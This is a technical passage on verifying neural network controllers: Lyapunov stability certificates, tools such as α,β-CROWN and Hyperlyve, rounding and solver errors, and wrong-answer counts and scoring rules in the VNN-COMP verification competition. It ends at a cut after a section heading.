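Control engineers call the machine being controlled the plant. At each time step, the controller reads the plant's state $x$, for example the angle and speed of a pendulum, and computes an action $u$. The plant then moves to a new state that depends on $x$ and $u$. Since a frozen controller always gives the same action in the same state, the controller and plant together form a single function $g$ that maps each state to the next.

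An equilibrium is a state that $g$ leaves unchanged. The target, such as a pendulum standing upright, has to be an equilibrium, and engineers usually choose coordinates that put it at zero. The target is asymptotically stable if, after any small enough disturbance, the system stays close to it and converges back to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target.

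A plant with one state variable and a controller with two neurons can illustrate this:

$$x_{\text{next}}=1.2x+u,\qquad u=-\bigl(\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,x-1)-1\bigr).$$

Without control, the state $x$ moves 20% further from zero at each step. The controller adds $-x$, cut off at $-1$ and 1, like a motor with limited force. When $x$ is between $-1$ and 1, the next state is therefore $0.2x$. Above 1, the controller can only add $-1$, so the next state is $1.2x-1$. From $x=4$, the state moves to 3.8, then to 3.56, and eventually settles at zero. From $x=6$, it moves to 6.2, then to 6.44, and never comes back. At exactly 5 it stays where it is, so 5 is an unwanted equilibrium.

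### A function that falls at every step

Simulating the loop from many starting states is a form of testing, so it can miss a bad one. The standard proof avoids following trajectories altogether. It uses a Lyapunov function $V$, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which assigns each state a number, much like an energy. The conditions are

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ for } x\ne 0,\qquad V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

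where $\kappa$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The last condition must hold throughout a level set, which here means all states with $V(x)<\rho$ for some $\rho$. A system that starts in the level set then stays in it, and after $t$ steps its value is at most $(1-\kappa)^t$ times the initial value. The value tends to zero, which only the target has, so the level set lies inside the region of attraction. The inspector has to check only one step, but from every state in the set.

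For the cut-off controller, $V(x)=|x|$ works. If $|x|$ is at most 1, the value falls by 80% in one step. If $|x|$ is larger, the next value is $1.2|x|-1$, which is smaller than $|x|$ exactly when $|x|<5$. The value therefore falls for every nonzero state with $|x|$ below 5. On the smaller range up to 4.9, it falls by at least 0.4% per step, so $\kappa=0.004$ satisfies the condition. The system does move this slowly near the edge, and it takes 21 steps to get from 4.9 to within 1 of the target.

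Suppose an inspector certifies the range up to 4.9 using a model with a plant factor of 1.2, but the true factor is 1.3. The value now falls only if $1.3|x|-1<|x|$, which requires $|x|<3.33$. From $x=4$, the real system moves to 4.2, then to 4.46, and keeps growing. The certificate is a valid proof about the model, but it is false for the real system, which diverges from almost a third of the certified range.

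A larger $\kappa$ gives some protection. Requiring the value to fall by at least 10% per step would have limited the certificate to states up to 3.33. Raising the factor by 0.1 increases the next value by at most 10% of $|x|$, so the value still falls everywhere below that limit. Verification can also let the uncertain quantity vary. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a version of the conditions that covers every state and every disturbance of bounded size. In the example, a level set of 3.33 with $\kappa=0.1$ tolerates an extra push of up to 0.33 at every step. The system then stays in the level set, but it may not settle at zero.

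### Keeping the state inside the verified region

Verifiers usually work on boxes, and showing that $V$ falls everywhere in the box isn't enough, because the state can leave the box even as $V$ falls. Suppose a verifier has checked the system $x_{\text{next}}=-0.9x$ on the states from $-1$ to 4, with $V(x)=|x|$. From $x=4$, the value of $V$ falls to 3.6, but the new state is $-3.6$, which lies outside the box, and the verifier hasn't checked the system's behavior there.

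To rule this out, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) finds the lowest value of $V$ among the states outside the box that the system could reach in one step. A system that starts in the box with a lower value of $V$ must stay there, because $V$ can only fall. In the example the lowest outside value is 1, so the method would certify the states with $|x|<1$.

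The tutorial instead adds the requirement to the property being verified. The verifier checks that, for every state in the box, either $V(x)\ge\rho$, or $V$ falls enough and the next state is in the box. In the example, $\rho$ can then rise to 1.11, since a state of 1.11 moves to $-1$, the edge of the box. The condition also does not restrict states where $V(x)\ge\rho$, which often lie in the corners of the box and from which the system may never settle.

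### Ways of checking the conditions

To use bound propagation, the verifier treats $V(g(x))-(1-\kappa)V(x)$ as one formula that contains the controller, the plant and two copies of $V$, and bounds it on pieces of the box. In the cut-off example, with $\kappa=0$ for simplicity, both neurons are active on the piece from 1 to 4.9. The formula there reduces to $0.2x-1$, which is at most $-0.02$, so a single bound proves that $V$ decreases on the whole piece.

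There are several alternatives:

- Satisfiability solvers search for a state that violates the conditions. The solver dReal can handle sines and other curved functions, but only up to a small numerical tolerance.
- Mixed-integer programs encode the ReLU neurons exactly, but they need a linear plant. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the box into cells and replace the plant's equations in each cell with linear upper and lower bounds. This keeps the check sound but makes it incomplete.
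- Semidefinite programs can prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For the cut-off controller near zero, $V(x)=x^2$ falls by $x^2-0.04x^2=0.96x^2$, which is itself a square. The method suits polynomial systems and needs reformulation for others.

The tutorial argues that these alternatives scale worse because they make little use of GPUs. It comes from the group that developed α,β-CROWN, so the independent comparisons with Hyperlyve below are a useful check. The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes a Lyapunov benchmark called LSNC-ReLU, where LSNC stands for Lyapunov-stable neural control. Its networks combine a trained controller, a plant and a function $V$, so the tools only have to check the conditions, not find $V$.

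### Why the target needs special handling

At the target, the value is zero and cannot fall further. Close to the target, it falls by so little that even a slightly loose bound makes the proof fail.

In the cut-off example, the value changes by $|0.2x|-|x|$ on the piece from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, with $\delta$ below 1. This change is never positive. However, the best linear upper bound on $|0.2x|$ over the piece is the constant $0.2\delta$, and no linear lower bound on $|x|$ is above zero at $x=0$, so the verifier's upper bound on the change is at least $0.2\delta$, however small the piece. Cutting exactly at zero solves this example, but a plant with several variables and curved equations rarely has such a cut.

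One remedy is to allow a small tolerance. An example in the tutorial uses $\kappa=0.1$ and accepts values of $V$ up to $0.9\,V(x)+10^{-6}$ after a step. Applying this bound repeatedly shows that $V$ eventually drops to about $10^{-5}$, but not that it reaches zero.

Another remedy is to leave a small core around the target out of the check. The inspector can then prove that the system enters the core, but this does not establish asymptotic stability, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out. If the core is itself a level set, a continuous-time system cannot leave it again, because the value falls over time everywhere around the core. A discrete-time system could jump out, so the inspector must also bound where one step from the core can lead.

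A small enough core is harmless for many machines, such as a drone that only needs to hover within a millimetre of its target. An engineer who needs the full result can often analyse the core separately, because most systems are nearly linear close to the target. The cut-off example is exactly linear there.

### Inspecting a finished controller or training it with its proof

The Lyapunov function is separate from the controller, so an inspector who receives a finished controller can try any $V$, and it does not matter where a passing one came from. If every $V$ tried fails, the controller may still be stable, because the search may have missed a suitable function.

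The usual search trains a neural network to act as $V$ and improves it with counterexamples. Take the system that jumps from side to side, and let $V(x)$ be $x$ for positive states and $c|x|$ for negative ones, with $c=2$ at first. From $x=1$ the system moves to $-0.9$, and the value rises from 1 to 1.8. The verifier returns $x=1$ as a counterexample, and training lowers $c$. If $c$ falls too far, say to 0.8, then $x=-1$ becomes a counterexample, because the value rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The search can stop once $c$ is between 0.9 and 1.11.

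A developer can also train the controller and $V$ together. This makes a proof easier to find because the controller can change too, but the proof covers only the new controller. The final check is still run on frozen networks, so the developer could deliver $V$ along with the controller, as in proof-carrying code.

A stability certificate means little unless it also gives the size of the region it covers, because joint training can produce a valid certificate for a very small region. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that training could satisfy the conditions by making $V$ large almost everywhere, which shrinks the level set to almost nothing. They therefore add a penalty when too few sampled states have a value of $V$ below $\rho$.

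### Results of certified training

Training on counterexamples removes individual violations, but it does not tighten the verifier's bounds. Shi and colleagues therefore train on the bounds, as Giraud and colleagues did for power grids. They divide the box into pieces and train the controller and $V$ to lower the certified bound on the violation in each piece. After every pass through the pieces, they split those where the bounds do not yet rule out a violation.

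The table compares their results with those of a counterexample-based method that Yang and colleagues published in 2024. For the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the earlier figures come from a different method. Region sizes are volumes in each system's own units, so they can be compared only within a row. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the new region as a share of the box.

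| System | State variables | Verification time, earlier → new | Certified region, earlier → new | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 33 s → 1.8 s | 239 → 505 | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s → 3.0 s | 18.3 → 20.8 | 58% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 132 s → 2.7 s | 0.037 → 1.35 | 8% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 h → 49 s | 3.29 → 54.4 | 1.0% |
| The same, with incomplete measurements | 8 | 8.9 h → 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ → 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

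In the last row the controller has to estimate part of the state from its sensors, so the state variables include the estimation errors. Shi and colleagues report that this certified region is 164 times as large as the earlier one. In eight dimensions, that makes it about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The small shares of the box are also partly due to the number of dimensions, since even a ball that touches every side of an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it.

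The new verification times depend on reusing work from training. For the eight-variable quadrotor, training took two hours and left the box divided into about 20 million pieces. α,β-CROWN finished in 0.8 hours when it started from these pieces, but had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the whole box. An inspector can safely accept such pieces from the developer after checking that together they cover the whole box, because the verifier still has to prove the property on each piece.

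Estimates of how much certified training speeds up verification vary. The tutorial reports that a quadrotor model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples, but gives no run times. Shi and colleagues' figures for the six-variable quadrotor show a speedup of about 27 times without the saved pieces and 80 times with them.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli used mixed-integer programs on two of the same systems, the pendulum and the path-following vehicle. Some of their networks for $V$ are positive away from the target by design, so the verifier only has to check that $V$ decreases. On the pendulum, with essentially the same torque limit and the same box as Shi and colleagues, their best type of network certified an average area of 132, compared with Shi and colleagues' 505. They then enlarged the box ring by ring, without retraining, until verification failed,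 which raised the average area to 821. Training, verification and enlargement took about four minutes per run.

A traditional $V$ can do better than a neural one. For the vehicle, a simple quadratic function certified an average area of 56 after enlargement, compared with 24 for the best type of neural network.

### Hyperlyve

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) verifies the controller as delivered and trains only $V$. It uses a ReLU network for $V$, which divides the state space into regions where $V$ is linear. The tool finds all of these regions by moving from each one to its neighbours, and checks many regions in parallel.

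Within a region, $V$ is linear and takes its lowest value at a corner, so the tool only has to evaluate $V$ at the corners to confirm that it is positive away from the target. Hyperlyve works in continuous time, where $V$ must fall at every moment. The rate of change of $V$ is its slope multiplied by the plant's velocity. The slope is constant within a region, so the verifier only has to bound the motion of the plant and its controller.

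The function $V(x)=|x|$ has two such regions, with slopes of $-1$ and 1. If the cut-off controller steers a continuous plant with velocity $0.2x+u$, then $V$ changes at the rate $0.2x+u$ where $x>0$. Above $x=1$ this rate is $0.2x-1$, which is negative until $x$ reaches 5, the same limit as before.

### How hard the check is

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU network $V$ is co-NP-complete. Co-NP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for proving that no counterexample exists. A counterexample, once found, quickly shows that $V$ fails the check, but no known method always confirms quickly that none exists.

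For the condition that $V$ decreases, the proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a quadratic function is zero or more anywhere in a flat-sided region. It sets the slope of $V$ to 1 along every coordinate and chooses a plant whose velocity components add up to the quadratic function. $V$ then fails to decrease exactly where the quadratic function is zero or more.

The proof has gaps. Like the original proof for ReLU networks, it does not show that a counterexample can be written with reasonably few digits. It also does not show that the constructed $V$ is positive away from the target, which the problem requires. The problem is very probably hard anyway, since ReLU verification is, but classifying it exactly needs a more careful proof.

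### Hyperlyve's speed and its certified region

According to its abstract, Hyperlyve finds the regions of ReLU networks over 150 times faster than competing tools. That figure comes from one aircraft collision-avoidance network, on which Hyperlyve took 8 seconds and Relucent took 1,212. Hyperlyve was about 44 times faster than the other competitor, RPM, which took 350 seconds. On three of the smaller networks, one of the competitors was faster than Hyperlyve. On the largest, with 6.4 million regions, Hyperlyve finished in 16 minutes, and neither competitor finished within the one-hour limit.

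The fairest comparison on stability gives each tool the same valid $V$ to check. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two tools in the 2026 verification competition, had access to a GPU, while Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
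| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 143 s |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 140 s | over 1 h | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 3.2–3.3 s |

These results show that working region by region can help a great deal. But only the pendulum and the robot arm have a neural controller, so the results for systems with up to ten variables do not show that Hyperlyve can certify neural controllers for systems that large. For the robot arm, training and checking $V$ took 53 minutes in total, just under the one-hour limit.

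Hyperlyve leaves out a core that extends $10^{-6}$ from the target in each direction. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, competing methods leave out cores that extend about $10^{-4}$ to 0.1. The smaller core is an advantage because it brings the result closer to asymptotic stability.

Their claim about the size of the certified region is weaker. They state that Hyperlyve certifies the entire box, while some competitors certify only a smaller region of attraction. But Hyperlyve's tests do not check whether the system stays in the box. One of their own benchmarks shows why this matters. It has the equations

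$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2,$$

where a dot means rate of change, and the box runs from $-10$ to 10 in both variables. At the corner where both are 10, $x_1$ grows at a rate of 90, so the system leaves the box immediately. Solving the equations shows that $x_1$ climbs to about 8,100 before it comes back. This system does converge from every starting point, but a check inside the box cannot prove that.

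Apart from the core, Hyperlyve's tests support any level set of $V$ that fits inside the box. To certify a larger region, the inspector could use the tutorial's condition that the system must not move outwards where the level set meets the edge of the box. The epidemic model satisfies this condition on its whole box, because its variables are shares of infected people and its equations keep them between 0 and 1.

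### Reachability analysis over a finite time

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next step. It needs no Lyapunov function, but it covers only as many steps as the inspector computes.

Computed bounds can widen at every step even when the system settles. If the cut-off example starts anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the true ranges after one, two and three steps are 0.1 to 0.8, 0.02 to 0.16 and 0.004 to 0.032. Interval arithmetic treats $1.2x$ and $u$ as independent, so it gives $-0.4$ to 1.3, then $-1.48$ to 1.96, then $-2.78$ to 3.35. The linear bounds used by α,β-CROWN usually widen more slowly than interval bounds over the steps, as they do over the layers of a network.

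Even exact bounds over a fixed number of steps don't cover later steps. If the state in the cut-off example starts at 5.001, it is still below 5.04 after 20 steps, so a proof that it stays below 5.5 for those 20 steps is correct, but the state passes 5.5 at step 35.

A proof that covers a finite time is enough for a task that ends, such as docking a spacecraft. It can also extend to all future time if the reachable set ends up inside the starting set. In the cut-off example, every state between $-3$ and 3 moves to a state between $-2.6$ and 2.6, so the system never leaves the original range. This proves that the system stays bounded, but proving that it settles still requires a Lyapunov function.

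ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify physical systems together with their controllers, has a category for neural network controllers, which ran again in 2025. Many of its problems concern a finite period, such as whether a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for a few seconds after the car ahead brakes. Solving such a problem shows that a tool can keep its bounds tight over that period, but doesn't prove that the controller returns the system to its target.

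## How a certificate can be wrong

A sound verifier never certifies a false property, but the proof of soundness usually assumes exact arithmetic. The actual program rounds numbers, may call a solver that tolerates small errors, and can contain bugs. The deployed model may also differ from the file the verifier checked.

### Rounding errors

In exact arithmetic, the order of addition does not affect a sum. Computers usually work in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps about seven decimal digits. It can store every whole number up to 16,777,216, but the next one it can store is 16,777,218. As a result,

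$$(16{,}777{,}216+1)-16{,}777{,}216=0,\qquad (16{,}777{,}216-16{,}777{,}216)+1=1.$$

In the first sum, adding 1 gives a number that the format cannot store, so the computer rounds it back to 16,777,216.

The same thing can happen in a network with one neuron:

$$y=\max(0,\;x+16{,}777{,}216)-16{,}777{,}216,\qquad 0\le x\le 1.$$

In exact arithmetic, $y=x$. A device that evaluates the formula from left to right in single precision outputs 0 for every $x$. If a compiler simplifies the formula first, which is legitimate because the neuron is always active, the constants cancel and the device outputs $x$.

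Rounding can therefore make a certificate false in two ways. A verifier that calculates in single precision may certify that $y$ never exceeds 0, although the exact function reaches 1. A verifier that calculates exactly will prove that $y$ is at least 0.5 whenever $x$ is at least 0.5, although the left-to-right device outputs 0. That proof is valid for the exact function, but the device computes a different one. More generally, published research concludes that a verifier's soundness in theory may not extend to the deployed network.

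Ordinary networks rarely contain such large constants, though someone trying to fool a verifier could add them. For a sum of $n$ products in single precision, the rounding error is at most about $n\times 6\times10^{-8}$ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For 100 products whose absolute values add up to 1,000 MW, this bound is about 0.006 MW. An error that small hardly matters for a certified violation of 5 MW, unless later layers amplify it. It matters much more in a stability proof, because close to the target the Lyapunov function may fall by less than the rounding error.

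### Solver tolerances

A mixed-integer solver treats a binary variable as 0 if it is close enough, for example within 0.00001. Venzke and colleagues used constants of 100,000 to encode the optimality conditions of the grid problem, so with that tolerance a factor that should be zero could be as large as 1. The solver can then accept impossible solutions, which can make the worst case look worse than it is but does not hide a violation.

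A solver's optimality tolerance can also hide a violation. Many solvers stop once the optimality gap is small, for example 0.01%. For the worst generator violation in the 2020 grid study, 3,658.5 MW, a 0.01% gap is 0.37 MW. An inspector who reports the largest violation found, instead of the solver's upper bound, may understate the worst case by that much.

A solver also discards a case when its computed bound is low enough, and rounding can make that bound slightly too low. For example, the claim that the two-neuron network $f$ from the earlier sections always stays below 0.5 is false, but only because of its value at $x=0.5$. If rounding turns the bound of 0.5 into 0.49999999 in both cases, the solver discards both and reports a proof.

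### Bugs, misread properties and unsound methods

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug anywhere in the bound calculation can produce a false proof. A verifier can also misread a limit in the property it is given and correctly prove the wrong property. The annual verification competition states its properties in a format called VNN-LIB, whose older version had no precise syntax and no standard software for reading it. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each team had to write its own reader, and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made readers in several programming languages. Every benchmark in the main track used it, but tools still fell back on the old version for constructs they did not support.

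Some methods are unsound by design. The 2020 grid study fixed neurons based on sampled data, and the competition tool SobolBox bases its whole verdict on samples. It samples the network's outputs, searches for higher and lower values near the extremes, and reports a property as proven if the range it has found contains no violation. Because that range comes from samples, it can understate the worst case but never overstate it. In its own description, SobolBox's verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound". Two other tools, NNV and n2v, include conformal prediction among their methods, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The competition's result tables do not show which method produced each verdict.

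### A different model from the one in use

Suppose an inspector certifies that the toy generator network never sets more than 55 MW. An engineer then quantises the network to fit a cheaper chip, and the rounding moves the second kink from 85 to 86 MW. The highest setting is now 56 MW, so the certificate is false for the quantised network. Compilation can also make a certificate false, as with the faulty compiler that Li and colleagues studied.

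The verified model can also differ from the original because someone simplified it to make it verifiable. A proof about the simplified model does not certify the original. In the 2026 benchmarks, for example, one database system's tree of small networks is replaced with a single larger network trained for the purpose. Another benchmark replaces the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network. The Lyapunov benchmark replaces even the plant, using a small ReLU network trained to approximate the motion of a quadrotor. These choices are reasonable for comparing tools.

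### How the competition judges answers

A tool receives 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. This discourages careless claims, but an error rate of one in 16 would be far too high for a safety certificate. A tool's score on a benchmark also cannot fall below zero, so after enough errors, further ones don't lower it.

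The organisers usually do not know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, so a false proof counts as correct unless some tool finds a counterexample. ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformer benchmark therefore earned full marks, although no other tool proved more than 123 of those properties.

Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could produce different outputs on different hardware, violating the property on one machine and satisfying it on another. They had not seen this in earlier competitions.

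The 2026 organisers revised the rule. They run each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program for executing networks. The input must lie exactly within the domain, and the output must meet the conditions that define a violation. If the output misses those conditions by at most 0.0001, they put the counterexample in a separate class. It still earns full points, but they cannot use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

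The rule allows no tolerance on inputs because a tolerance would change the claim being checked. For example, the toy network sets at most 50 MW for loads between 60 and 80 MW, reaching exactly 50 MW at a load of 80 MW. If the judges allowed inputs to exceed the domain by 0.01 MW, a load of 80.01 MW would count as a counterexample, because it gives 50.01 MW. One tool could then prove the 50 MW limit for the original range while another refuted it for the slightly wider one, and both would be right.

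The small tolerance on outputs is also meant to keep a tool from losing 150 points if a genuine violation of 0.000001 MW disappears because the reference program rounds differently. The organisers concede that the reference program also rounds, so the result in a borderline case still depends on the software that runs the network.

### Wrong answers in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the number of incorrect answers in the main track. Kaulen and colleagues counted them twice, once with no tolerance for counterexamples and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. A dash means that the tool did not take part.

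| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Vibecheck, Bright, n2v | – | – | 0 |

These figures include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. An invalid counterexample may lead an operator to reject a good model, but anyone can expose the error by running the network. A false proof may lead the operator to deploy a dangerous model.

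Agate's error total is a poor measure of how many false proofs it produced. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples Agate submitted, and none of them earned credit. At least 14 of its errors were false alarms about properties that α,β-CROWN proved. α,β-CROWN's single error must also have been an invalid counterexample, because no other tool gave an answer on that problem that could have contradicted a proof.

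The increase for NeuralSAT is harder to explain. If all 94 errors were false proofs, they would make up 5.4% of the proofs it reported. But 86 of them come from the sentence-classification benchmark, which was also in the 2025 competition. Both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so if the listing is correct, a new bug did not cause the increase. The cause may be the stricter rule on inputs, which now counts a counterexample as wrong if it lies outside the domain by a rounding error. The sentence-classification benchmark also accounts for 54 of nnenum's 58 errors.

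In 2025, 433 accepted proofs, 382 of them by SobolBox, counted as errors only because the small tolerance made the counterexamples against them valid. Some may have been correct for the exact question, but others were probably false, because an input just outside the domain often has a neighbour inside it that also breaks the property. The strict rule avoids rejecting correct proofs in borderline cases, but it also accepts some false ones. SobolBox's drop to two errors in 2026 is not clear evidence that it improved, since it reported only 204 proofs that year, compared with 1,122 in 2025.

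A tool with no errors has passed a weaker test than the number of instances suggests. A false proof can be detected only on an instance that has a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 1,182 instances. But most tools search for counterexamples before they try to prove anything, and SuperSimple's basic search found them for 1,007. When this search succeeds, a tool usually stops before its proof code runs, so at most a few hundred instances test whether that code would accept a false property.

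### Benchmarks with known answers

*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this weakness by planting counterexamples that a search is unlikely to find. Its designers train each network to give wrong answers at a few chosen inputs and correct, robust answers at most others. The usual search then fails, and the tool has to start verifying. Any proof it reports is false, because the planted counterexample contradicts it. The original collection contains 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, including vision transformers and networks with smooth activation functions.

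The 2026 competition used a smaller version with two ReLU networks and 60 properties. Five tools each proved 14 of these, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the proved properties. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39. CORA and SuperSimple found none, but they made no errors because they gave no answer where they had neither a proof nor a counterexample. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so readers should treat its tool's success at finding counterexamples with some caution, although a competitor found most of them too.

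Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, with a construction like the one Katz and colleagues used to argue that verification is hard. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, chose 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so the right verdicts are known in advance. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple made 14 errors, all on puzzles with a solution. The properties compare outputs with exact thresholds of 0 and 1, so a rounding error could produce a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

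Both benchmarks in the competition use plain ReLU networks, so they do not test the code that handles the sines, cosines and products in the power flow benchmark. A bug in that code could go unnoticed.

### Rounding outwards

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the one-neuron example, the sum $x+16{,}777{,}216$ then lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. The range is twice as wide as necessary, but it contains the true values. To cover a device that may add numbers in any order, the inspector also has to widen the bounds on each sum by the error limit given earlier.

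PyRAT's developers say it is sound in floating point when it runs on an ordinary processor. They do not extend this claim to GPUs, where fast matrix routines generally have no setting for the direction of rounding. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 proofs. No other team claimed floating-point soundness in its description for the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN can calculate in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits. This makes rounding errors far smaller but does not prove they are harmless, and it needs more memory and time.

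### Verifying the quantised network

An inspector can avoid the mismatch between the file and the chip by verifying the quantised network itself. If the chip calculates with whole numbers and none of them grows too large to store, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. But rounding between layers turns the network's smooth slopes into small steps, which are harder to bound. PyRAT can represent these steps because it supports the function that rounds a number down.

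The competition provides little evidence that current tools can prove much about heavily quantised networks. In the traffic-sign benchmark, most of the weights are $-1$ or 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine. Those nine may also be false, so this does not show that current tools cannot produce such proofs.

Alternatively, the inspector can certify every network whose weights lie within a rounding error of the original. If the second kink of the toy network may lie anywhere between 84.5 and 85.5 MW, the highest setting is 55.5 MW. This bound is slightly looser than the one for the exact weights, but it holds for any rounding within that range. The latest version of NNV can analyse such changes to the weights. The chip may also round the values passed between layers, and the inspector must allow for that separately.

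### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also write down its reasoning so that a separate program can check it. For the claim that $f$ never exceeds 0.5, the proof would list the two cases from the β-CROWN example, with the second neuron first inactive and then active, and the multiplier of 1 for each:

$$x+1\cdot(0.5-x)=0.5,\qquad (1-x)+1\cdot(x-0.5)=0.5.$$

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything, that the multipliers are not negative, and that the sums are right. It can do this in exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers. As long as the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier's search cannot lead to a false certificate.

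Large proofs take a lot of storage and checking time. The stability proof for the eight-variable quadrotor, for example, divided the domain into about 20 million pieces, and a checker would have to go through all of them. Computing with exact fractions is also much slower than with floating point. The proof still applies only to the file that the checker reads, so the device's arithmetic can still differ from the exact arithmetic in the proof.

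NeuralSAT's developers have published research on generating and checking such proofs. The competition does not yet require them, but the organisers describe this as a longer-term goal.

### Comparing tools

The simplest safeguard available now is to run a second verifier, which is more useful the more the two tools differ. SuperSimple uses the same library for computing bounds as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could mislead both. NNV and n2v are also related, since n2v is NNV's successor from the same university. Many of the tools can also call the same commercial solver, Gurobi. PyRAT is a better check on α,β-CROWN because it was developed separately and uses a different technique to bound networks.

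The verification tool ACT tests its computed bounds by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the results fall within them. A result outside the bounds reveals a bug, but agreement on the samples doesn't prove that the bounds hold for other inputs.

Checking a proof with a second tool takes extra computing time, and the second tool can confirm only what it can prove itself. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties in the main track and PyRAT proved 1,586, so PyRAT could confirm at most 80% of α,β-CROWN's proofs. On the power flow benchmark, PyRAT could confirm at most 34 of α,β-CROWN's 62 proofs. Vibecheck proved 60 properties on that benchmark, but it uses some of the same published techniques as α,β-CROWN, so its agreement is weaker evidence that a proof is correct.

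## What a certificate leaves open when a model is approved and used

If a second verifier confirms the proof, and the network on the chip is exactly the one the inspector checked, then the certificate is true. An operator still has to decide whether to use the network, and the certificate helps with only part of that decision because it covers only the stated set of inputs, limit and model of the physics.

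### Inputs outside the domain

The certificate for the toy generator network covers loads between 60 and 100 MW. At a load of 115 MW, the network sets the generator to −5 MW, which makes no sense. Nothing in the network prevents this, so a separate check has to confirm that each load is within the certified range before the operator uses the result.

A run-time monitor is a program that checks whether each input is inside the certified domain. If linear inequalities define the domain, the monitor only has to evaluate them. It doesn't need to detect unusual inputs, because the guarantee is the same for rare and common load patterns inside the domain.

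Measurement errors complicate the check. If a meter can be wrong by up to 1 MW, the real load may be 100.5 MW when the meter reads 99.5 MW. The generator limit still holds, because the setting depends only on the reading the network receives. Line flows depend on the real load, so to check line limits the inspector has to treat the real load and the reading as separate variables that may differ by up to 1 MW.

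Even describing the domain is hard when the inputs are images. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a second network, an encoder, to measure the feature that the spec sheet limits, such as the angle of a face, so the check depends on the encoder's accuracy. The range on the sheet can also be wider than what the auditor verified. The auditor verifies an interval around each training image and summarises the intervals, for example by taking the average lower end minus one standard deviation and the average upper end plus one standard deviation. Suppose two training images have feature values of 0 and 10, each with a verified margin of 1. The verified intervals are −1 to 1 and 9 to 11, but the summary is −1 to 11. A new image with a value of 5 passes the check although it lies in neither verified interval.

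When an input fails the check, a grid operator can use a conventional solver instead, if there is time. Replacing the load of 115 MW with 100 MW before running the neural network would keep the setting within its certified range, but other generators would have to supply the missing 15 MW, which the certificate does not cover.

In a feedback loop, the backup also has to act early enough. The cut-off controller from the section on closed-loop stability is certified for states up to 4.9. Beyond 5, no controller limited to actions between −1 and 1 can bring the state back, because even the strongest action leaves it further out than before. If an outside push can add 0.2 at each step, the state can move from 4.9 to 5.08, which is already beyond recovery. The controller can withstand such pushes indefinitely only from states up to 4, so a monitor that waits for the state to pass 4.9 switches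 to the backup too late.

Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the combination. (Ammann directs a programme of the same name at ARIA, a British government research funder.) If the backup can recover from every state the monitor allows, the proof doesn't depend on the main controller's weights, so that controller can be a network too large to verify.

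### Limits that miss what people care about

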